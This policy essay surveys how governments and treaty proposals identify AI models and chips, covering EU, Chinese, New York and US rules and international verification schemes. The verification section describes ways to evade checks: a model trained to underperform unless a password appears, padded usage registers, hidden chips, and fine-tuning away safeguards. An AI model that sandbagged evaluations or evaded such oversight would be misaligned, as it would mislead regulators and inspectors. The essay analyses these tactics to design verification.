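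If the threshold stayed fixed, it would also cover more users over time. By 2026, people could download many models at least as capable as GPT-4 and run them on their own machines, and all those users would have to check the registry. Officials could keep raising the threshold, but then models that were worrying enough to register in 2023 would drop off the list without having become less capable.

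The United States has not adopted the proposal. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted it with the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

### The European Union's two lists

The final AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has separate lists for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

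Developers plan their computing in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. At that point the model has no final weights to hash, so the name in the notification refers to a planned model.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 comes closer to identifying the finished model. It includes a documentation form, which developers fill in and give to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers enter the model's name (the form's example is "Llama 3.1-405B"), the names of any models it is based on, and evidence of its authenticity where available. This evidence can be a hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service. The address identifies only a server, onto which the developer can load other weights at any time.

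The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model, through the developer's interface or by other technical means. Developers that obstruct it risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Officials could probably use these powers to check whether the weights behind a service match a declared hash, though the Act doesn't make this a routine check.

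The second list is a database of high-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Most of the database will be public, with a restricted section for uses such as policing and border control. The provider registers itself and each system before selling it. An entry includes the system's trade name, any other reference needed to trace it, its purpose, the countries where it is available, and whether the provider has withdrawn it.

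For most of these systems, the provider also carries out the assessment that the law requires before sale, so the database mainly records what companies have concluded about their own products. National authorities can check these conclusions later. After a substantial modification, the provider must reassess the system and update the entry. But an entry has no separate field for the underlying model. If a recruitment company replaces one language model with another and decides that this isn't a substantial modification, the entry may not change.

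The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Union passed in 2026, postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so companies have little reason to fill the database before then. The rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys apply from August 2028, but the database doesn't cover those systems.

The Omnibus negotiations also concerned systems that are on the high-risk list but do only a minor task. A company may decide, for example, that its recruitment tool is exempt because it only sorts applications into folders. Under the 2024 Act, the company still has to register the tool. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement to reduce paperwork. The member states' governments wanted to keep it, and it seems to have survived in the final law. These entries show officials where to look for companies that have wrongly exempted themselves.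 Without them, officials could not use the database to tell a wrongly exempted system from one that never needed to be registered.

### When a modified model counts as new

The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on when a modified general-purpose model counts as new. Everything the original developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) counts as the same model. A company could train the model further for a year and release ten versions, each with a different hash, and it would still have to keep documenting them as one model.

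If another company modifies the model using more than one third of the original training compute, the result counts as a new model. That company must then document the new model, and notify the Commission if it poses a systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

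Suppose company A trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which makes it a model with systemic risk. Company B's threshold is one third of that, 2 × 10^25, but it drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 if B can't find out the original figure. The times in the table assume that B has 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed.

| Operations B adds | Time needed | If B knows A's figure | If B can't know or estimate it |
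|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 4 minutes | Same model | Same model |
| 5 × 10^24 | 14 days | Same model | New model |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | 72 days | New model | New model |

The second row is odd because the modification is the same in both columns, yet whether it creates a new model depends on what B knows. If A publishes its compute, B may have less paperwork.

The first row matters more for safety. Four minutes of fine-tuning on that many chips is a lot for an ordinary user, and it could be enough to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The modified model would still count as A's under the one-third rule. SALT II's 5 percent rule had a similar problem, because a missile's weight was only a rough guide to its capabilities. But a 5 percent change in throw-weight at least changed the missile's useful load, whereas the training compute used for a modification indicates very little about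 its effect.

Several companies could also modify the same model in turn. If three of them each add 30% of A's compute, they add 90% in total, but on a plain reading of the guidelines none has made a new model. The Commission could interpret the rule differently, since the guidelines call one third an indicative criterion and aren't legally binding.

The rule has practical advantages. Companies can usually estimate compute without running tests, and the thousands of people who fine-tune public models on a few chips don't have to contact the Commission. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. A rule designed to spare small companies unnecessary duties may well need a high threshold, but that threshold also makes it a poor way to track dangerous variants.

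### China's filing numbers

Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file them with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company has ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment. The regulator then issues a number, which the company must display with a link to the public part of the filing. The company must report any changes to the filed information within ten working days. Rules from 2023 extended the filing requirement to algorithms that generate text, images, voices or video.

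An algorithm number identifies a company's algorithm for a stated purpose, not a particular set of weights. One company can have many numbers, for example one for ranking videos and another for generating speech.

A second filing covers generative AI services for the public, such as chatbots, and its numbers are often readable. Alibaba's chatbot Tongyi Qianwen received ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which consists of the province, the model's name and a date. Alibaba has since released several generations of the model, known abroad as Qwen, but the number cannot be used to tell them apart. The 2023 rules for generative AI have no numerical test for when a retrained model must be filed again, whereas the European rules use one-third.

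Apps that use someone else's filed model go through a simpler local registration and must show users the model's name and number. Hundreds of apps can therefore display the same number. The number identifies the model that an app's operator claims to use, but users have no practical way to check the claim.

By the end of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had counted 748 filed generative AI services and 435 registered apps or features, up from 302 and 105 a year earlier. The totals have presumably grown a good deal since.

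China does more than the European Union to check a service before it gets a number. The company tests its model against a technical standard, whose requirements include refusing at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. It also gives officials accounts so they can question the service themselves. Many of the forbidden answers are political. Because the tests examine what the service will say, they don't establish which weights produce the answers. If the company later replaced the model with one that avoided the forbidden answers equally well, the number would still appear valid.

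The filing requirement doesn't apply to models that a company or research institute uses only internally. A foreign government that wanted to know about China's most powerful models could use the list to find the companies behind public chatbots, but the model it worried about most might be exempt from filing.

### New York registers companies

New York registers developers under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. The portal belongs to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

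The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, that total includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The 10,000 H100s from the earlier example would take about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. Only "large" frontier developers have to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

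The statute, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), lists what a developer has to enter:

- its identity and every name under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its significant owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with at least 5%, including former owners from the past five years
- three contacts, of whom the first answers the state's questions

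The statute's list of required information doesn't include models, though DIGIT can ask for more. The state will learn from this form who owned 5% of a private AI company four years ago, but not how many models the company has trained. Developers have to renew the statement every two years, after a material change, or when ownership of "the frontier model" changes, even though the form has no field for models.

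A register of companies avoids most of the trouble with model names, because a company such as Anthropic doesn't need a new entry whenever it launches, renames or retrains a model. There will be few entries, so DIGIT can read them all. Officials also know whom to call when something goes wrong.

The Act covers models in separate documents. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries could be more informative than a list of products. If OpenAI still uses the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra internally, the company's summary should cover that model's risks.

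Anyone looking up a model will have to start with its developer. DIGIT will publish the list of registered developers, without their contacts. A customer could find Anthropic on the list, then search its website for a report on Fable 5, which would identify the model by a name Anthropic chose. The register would not show whether that report describes the weights the customer is using today.

The revenue test, which spares small businesses, also leaves out some developers that an inspector would want to know about. The 290-day run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A start-up could raise that from investors before selling anything. It would then have a very powerful model and would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to register.

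A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine it $1,000 for every day that a statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information. A year of fines would total $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. Companies will probably register anyway, because the form is easy to fill in and openly breaking the law would be embarrassing. When The Paypers covered the portal, a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that failed to register.

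The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a missing report or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and up to $3 million for each later one. She announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT was also new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* mentions the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee, less than four months before the law takes effect.

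A new state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, so it may eventually compare the companies' documents with their models. California's similar law has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting that law into practice, describes its approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify the claims. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluations. New York has so far set up a system for receiving documents, and it will need the centre or a similar body to verify them.

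### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government did not need a register to stop two models in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night.

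The full letter doesn't appear to be public, but Bloomberg saw a copy, and The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main sentence. That sentence applies to "the Mythos or Fable models" and contains no version number, hash, compute threshold or measure of capability. The rest of the letter may define the models more precisely, but as far as outsiders can tell, the government identified them by their commercial names.

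The names were good enough in this case because the letter went to the one company that sold both products and ran them on servers it controlled. Both sides knew what the letter meant, and anybody with an account could see that Anthropic had complied. A letter to the developer would have achieved much less if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's weights.

Even so, "Mythos or Fable models" could cover a future Fable 6, or only the two versions that existed. If Anthropic had offered the same weights under a third name, the quoted words would not have covered them, although Lutnick would have been unlikely to accept that argument. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* notes that Anthropic's other models were unaffected. These included Opus 4.8, so a user who had received an Opus 4.8 answer under the name Fable 5 on 11 June could have asked Opus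 4.8 directly on 13 June.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. His letter did not mention restoring access to Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but allowing it first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who would use the model. The two names made it easy to separate vetted organisations from the public. A hash of the weights could not have done this, because both versions share the same weights.

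On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew all the controls. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Future models have no names or weights yet, so this promise attaches to the company, as an entry in New York's register does.

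Lutnick's first letter gave no reason for the order. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. If Anthropic was right about the reason, the order's wording covered more than it needed to, because a corrected Fable 5 would still have been a Fable model and would have remained subject to the order until the government withdrew the letter.

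### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which defines a category of models by their capabilities. The order instructs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

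Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. A separate section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and similar organisations get access to covered models where appropriate.

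The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if major developers don't take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Under a voluntary scheme with a classified threshold, a developer that doesn't ask may never learn that its model is covered.

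The agencies had until the beginning of August to finish the framework. That month, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House now intended to keep it secret. She accepts that some of the tests have to be classified. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid would help people who want to break into one. But she argues that the government should publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, so that developers can predict before training ends whether their models will face a review. Export controls have worked like this for decades. The government published limits, such as those on the key length of encryption software, and companies could check their products against them while the government kept its own methods secret.

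The public measure for AI could be training compute, which developers know in advance. De Mooy would use it only as a first screen, because developers can stay just below a threshold, better algorithms achieve more with the same compute, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can add capabilities with little additional compute. She would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and a way to detect important changes after training. This seems better than relying on either measure alone. A compute threshold would miss a small model that is unusually good at hacking, and developers and customers can't tell whether the government applied a secret capability threshold consistently.

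The order contains no rule for the designation when a developer changes the model. Even with the same weights, a new harness can greatly change a model's performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The NSA's testers have presumably had to choose a harness and decide how much reasoning to allow. As long as those choices are secret, a developer whose own tests put a model just below the threshold can't know whether the NSA would get the same result.

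## How proposed AI agreements would use declared identifiers

New York and the European Union can demand documents from companies under their jurisdiction, but neither can send officials into a data centre in China. An agreement between rival governments would have to specify what each side declares and how the other may check it. Most of the detailed proposals for such an agreement come from researchers.

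### What each side would declare

The most specific register is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. Within 120 days, each country would give a joint technical body a register of every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Each entry would list the cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". Countries would update the register at least every 90 days.

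New START allowed only five days to report a change in a missile's status. MIRI's draft makes up for its slower updates by requiring permission to move chips. A country has to announce a transfer 14 days ahead and wait for the technical body to approve it, and inspectors may watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction, so an owner can't explain a missing chip by saying it burned out. The words "where available" are a weakness, because a country could claim that its older chips have no readable numbers, and inspectors could then only count them.

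The draft covers models through reports on training runs. A country must report the code, the data and the expected compute before any run above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s could finish in about a week. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can also ask for the finished model itself, not just a hash of it.

Harack and colleagues' proposal would let states keep their models and data secret. A state's data centres would hash the code, data and weights they use, and the other side would receive only the hashes. To have these checked, the state would load the originals into a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Computers there would compare the originals with the hashes, run the other side's secret tests and report the results. The hashes could come from security features that some chips already have, or from new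 devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to build and deploy, though they leave open how hard this would be on a large scale. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

Baker and colleagues would have states declare what they do with large numbers of AI chips, meaning thousands of them over several months. They describe six layers of evidence for checking these declarations:

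1. Security features inside the chips log traces of what the chips ran.
2. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors measure signals such as power use, and trusted chips elsewhere repeat samples of the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for contradictions.
6. Intelligence agencies collect their own information.

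According to Baker and colleagues, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so several together would be very hard to evade. Harack and colleagues show that if a cheater has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading a second, independent check, the chance of evading both is 1%.

A chip missing from the register escapes the three technical layers at once, because inspectors can't read the log of a chip they don't know about or attach a sensor to it. Only people and intelligence agencies are left to find it. The layers that rely on them need the least preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. They also expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

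### A register of chip use

A list of chips and their locations doesn't show what the chips are used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a second register, in which a data centre records its chips' activities. Inspectors check the entries and then work out whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a violation.

Suppose the developer of model X has declared 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide

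10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

The developer reports 6.5 million chip-hours for answering users and 500,000 for maintenance, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. At 40% of full speed, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the unexplained chip-hours are enough for about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. That is below the limit for new models in MIRI's draft but above its limit of 10^23 for further training of existing ones, so inspectors would want an explanation.

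A register with little detail, such as "chips 1 to 10,000, June, answering users", takes very little effort to keep and reveals few secrets. But the developer can pad it by attributing other work to the declared use. If answering users took only 5 million chip-hours, the developer has hidden 1.5 million chip-hours of other work, enough for a training run of about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. A power meter would show busy chips in either case. To detect the padding, inspectors would have to know how efficiently the declared work could run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

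Full training transcripts would give inspectors something to rerun, but they contain the developer's data and methods. One compromise is a brief register in which each line comes with a hash of the full record behind it. Inspectors would pick lines at random, and the developer would supply those records to a neutral data centre. Suppose 20 lines out of 1,000 are false and inspectors check 100. Each false line has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance that all of them escape is about

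0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

The inspectors therefore have about an 88% chance of finding at least one, provided that a rerun always exposes a false line.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting what the chips can do. Inspectors could connect groups of, say, 128 chips to the outside through cables too slow for large-scale training but fast enough for text. A brief register would then be much easier to trust, because a group couldn't usefully join a large training run whatever its owner declared. The slow cables would not help enforce a rule on deployment, since they would carry text from an unapproved model as easily as from an approved one.

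### From the evaluated model to the user

Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that powerful models may be widely deployed only after an evaluation has found their risks manageable. To enforce this rule for a particular model, inspectors have to link the answers users receive to the file evaluators tested.

| Link | What the identifier shows | What the developer could substitute | Further check |
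|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated weights | The hash identifies the exact file the evaluators tested | A model trained to hide its abilities during tests | Secret tests, and a review of the training code and data |
| Registry entry | The entry connects the hash to a test result | A later version under the same name | A new hash for every version, and a rule on when to test again |
| Data centre | The entry names the sites where X may run | A copy at another site | Visits to declared sites, and a search for undeclared ones |
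| Chips | Serial numbers show that the declared chips are present | Other weights in the same chips | Signed statements from the chips about the weights they have loaded |
| Answers | A signature shows that the developer sent them | Answers from another model | Recalculating sampled answers with the registered weights |

In the first link, evaluators can test the right file and still get the wrong result. Harack and colleagues describe a developer that trains a model to perform poorly unless a query contains a password. The evaluators see a weak model, and the developer later uses the password to unlock a strong one with the same hash. Inspectors might find the password in the training code or data, but the code may be the developer's most sensitive secret. Harack and colleagues would therefore let people read the code only sparingly, and they doubt that automated tools can entirely replace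 human inspectors.

The registry entry also has to record the harness, the reasoning effort and the version of the safeguards, because the test result may no longer apply if any of them changes.

Compression is an easier case, even though it produces a new hash. The developer could hand over its compression program, and the neutral data centre could run it on the registered weights. If the result had the same hash as the version in use, inspectors would know where that version came from and would need only a short test to see whether compression had changed the model's behaviour. This works only if the program gives exactly the same result each time, which is easier to arrange for compression than for training.

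The link between the weights and the chips is technically the hardest to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a protected part of the chip during both evaluation and deployment, and comparing the code and weights used in each. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a government. A device on the network cable offers a separate check, because it could detect a 2-terabyte model being sent to the chips. But it would miss weights already stored inside the server, so inspectors would have to examine the storage first and then seal the machine.

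For the answers, the developer must not choose the sample. A network device could record a hash of every answer as it leaves the building, and inspectors could then ask for any of them. If 1% of answers came from an unregistered model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Inspectors would still have to recognise that answer, and small calculation errors make this difficult when the two models are similar. The sample would also contain private conversations, another reason to do the check in the neutral data centre.

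The two governments would also have to define "widely deployed". A laboratory that gives an unevaluated model to 5,000 of its own researchers has not released the model to the public, but those researchers may be using it for the work that worries the other government.

### Chips that no register lists

Even if inspectors can confirm every link for model X, they learn nothing about chips outside the register. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a register of chip locations in seven of them. The proposals differ much more in how they would look for chips that nobody has declared:

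| Proposal | Ways of finding hidden sites |
|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Satellites, power use, vibrations and similar physical signals, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews and informants, monitoring where researchers work |
| MIRI's draft | Satellites, aircraft, power use, whistleblowers, interviews and informants, monitoring where researchers work |
| Harack and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft, power use, whistleblowers, interviews and informants |
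| Baker and colleagues | Satellites, aircraft, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews and informants |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None |

Scher and Thiergart have the longest list in the comparison but don't rely on it heavily. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because they expect developers to become better at training one model across many small sites, which would make each site harder to notice. Al Ramiah and colleagues also rely on tracking, but they would need a search to deal with chips sold before the agreement began.

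Koopmanschap and Barten explain that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If they can't follow production at some factory, the agreement can halt production there. The initial search has no such fallback. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts, so inspectors could not simply visit them all.

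People may know about sites that satellites miss, but Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret government project. The government could choose loyal staff, threaten their families, or keep the project from anyone who might talk. Harack and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work in open research but not in militaries. MIRI's draft adds challenge inspections, which a country can request at a suspicious site, though inspectors would still need a reason to suspect it.

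The deployment rule probably depends less on this search than a cap on training does, because a public service with millions of users is hard to hide. A secret training run has no public users who could reveal it, and neither does a model that only an intelligence agency runs.

### Whether to start with an incomplete register

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues for starting early, because export controls already give governments a reason to check where chips are, and the same methods could later be used in an international agreement. These methods include tracing export papers, visits, video tours directed by an auditor, and measuring how quickly a chip replies. Visits are an established but invasive method. Measuring reply times is much less intrusive, and using it for export controls would show whether this untried method works.

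Delay also makes the register harder to complete, because every unrecorded sale adds to the chips that inspectors will later have to find. A country that had never counted its chips before probably could not meet the 120-day deadline in MIRI's draft.

The opposing argument is that a weak register helps those who plan to cheat. MIRI's draft considers starting with the largest data centres and adding smaller ones later, but warns that this could give states more time to hide chips. A published definition of a registrable chip would also give companies a reason to design chips that fall outside it. After the United States limited chip exports to China, Nvidia designed new chips for that market. Governments might also become less vigilant because they had a register, even though, as Koopmanschap and Barten put it, a regime that can't find hidden facilities monitors only what actors choose to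 show.

Starting the register early still seems better to me, as long as nobody treats it as proof of compliance. A state can hide chips without a register too, and probably more easily.

### Secrets and targets

Military planners have a strong reason to object to a register of data centres, because it is also a list of targets. MIRI's draft treats this vulnerability partly as an advantage, because putting the chips in fewer places makes it easier for other countries to disable them if a government breaks the agreement. A government that fears an attack for some other reason would see it as a disadvantage.

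Theft is a separate risk. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could receive finished models, so one theft there could expose the work of several countries. The draft provides for strong security, but a rival's intelligence service would have strong reason to try to breach it. A neutral data centre would be an equally attractive target while it held models.

The strongest reply is that a register doesn't need most of this information. Satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so declaring them reveals little. For more sensitive sites, Harack and colleagues suggest hashing the list, much as Richard Garwin proposed for warheads, and revealing entries later or on request. The delay could start at several months and shrink as the two sides gain confidence. States could also exempt a few sites at first. Withholding entries lowers the risk of an attack, but a false entry might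 go undetected until someone asks to see it.

Visits to AI data centres also reveal less than visits to weapons plants, because an inspector who walks past racks of chips learns little about the models on them. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI chips away from weapons and other equipment that inspectors must not see.

Weights are different because anyone who copies them has the whole model. I think the objection is valid against giving the weights to a technical body, but not against registering their hashes.

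### How far missile precedents apply

MIRI's draft relies on arms control precedents throughout. Members of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their large warships, and START I's members exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at a missile factory's gate could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them. Chips suit this approach fairly well because they are physical objects from a small number of factories, but they are harder to identify from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips emit nothing comparable to the radiation that can reveal nuclear material at a border.

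Critics can fairly say that the model is the dangerous thing, and that a model is a file which, unlike a missile, can be copied and sent by email. The usual answer is that a model can't run without chips, so limiting chips also limits what anyone can do with a copy.

This answer works for training and mass deployment, but much less well for a small group running a stolen model. Sixteen H100s, the largest set that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold a trillion-weight model compressed to 8 bits per weight, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Those chips couldn't run the model for a whole country, but they might be enough for a group planning cyberattacks. For models whose weights are already public, the draft acknowledges that governments can't prevent use and aims only to prevent large modifications.

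Missile precedents therefore apply to chips and to uses of AI that need many chips, but they can't be used to count copies of a model. The closest substitute for counting is to keep the weights in a closely monitored data centre, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and that has to start before the first copy leaves.

### What the governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages that the two governments published. These also mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a further meeting in or by November, but neither mentions registers, identifiers or verification.

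The White House calls the dialogue between the two governments the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference does little harm in a dialogue, but a register would need a shared definition of what belongs in it.

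US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the closest the talks have come to the deployment rule, but exchanging practices would not oblige either country to test a particular model or to show that the tested model is the one in use.

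The incident channel could use identifiers even if no treaty set limits. If China warned that someone had used a downloadable model to attack a power grid, the model's hash would let American companies check whether they had the same file.

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Trump, speaking at the wider summit there, opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on guardrails but gives no details of them, and the agreement is unconfirmed.

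Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Export controls would make a chip register particularly awkward for China. If China declared smuggled chips, American prosecutors could use the serial numbers to trace the buyers. An agreement would probably have to prohibit this use of the register, or China would have a good reason not to declare those chips.

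Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have published a proposal for a shared register of chips or models.
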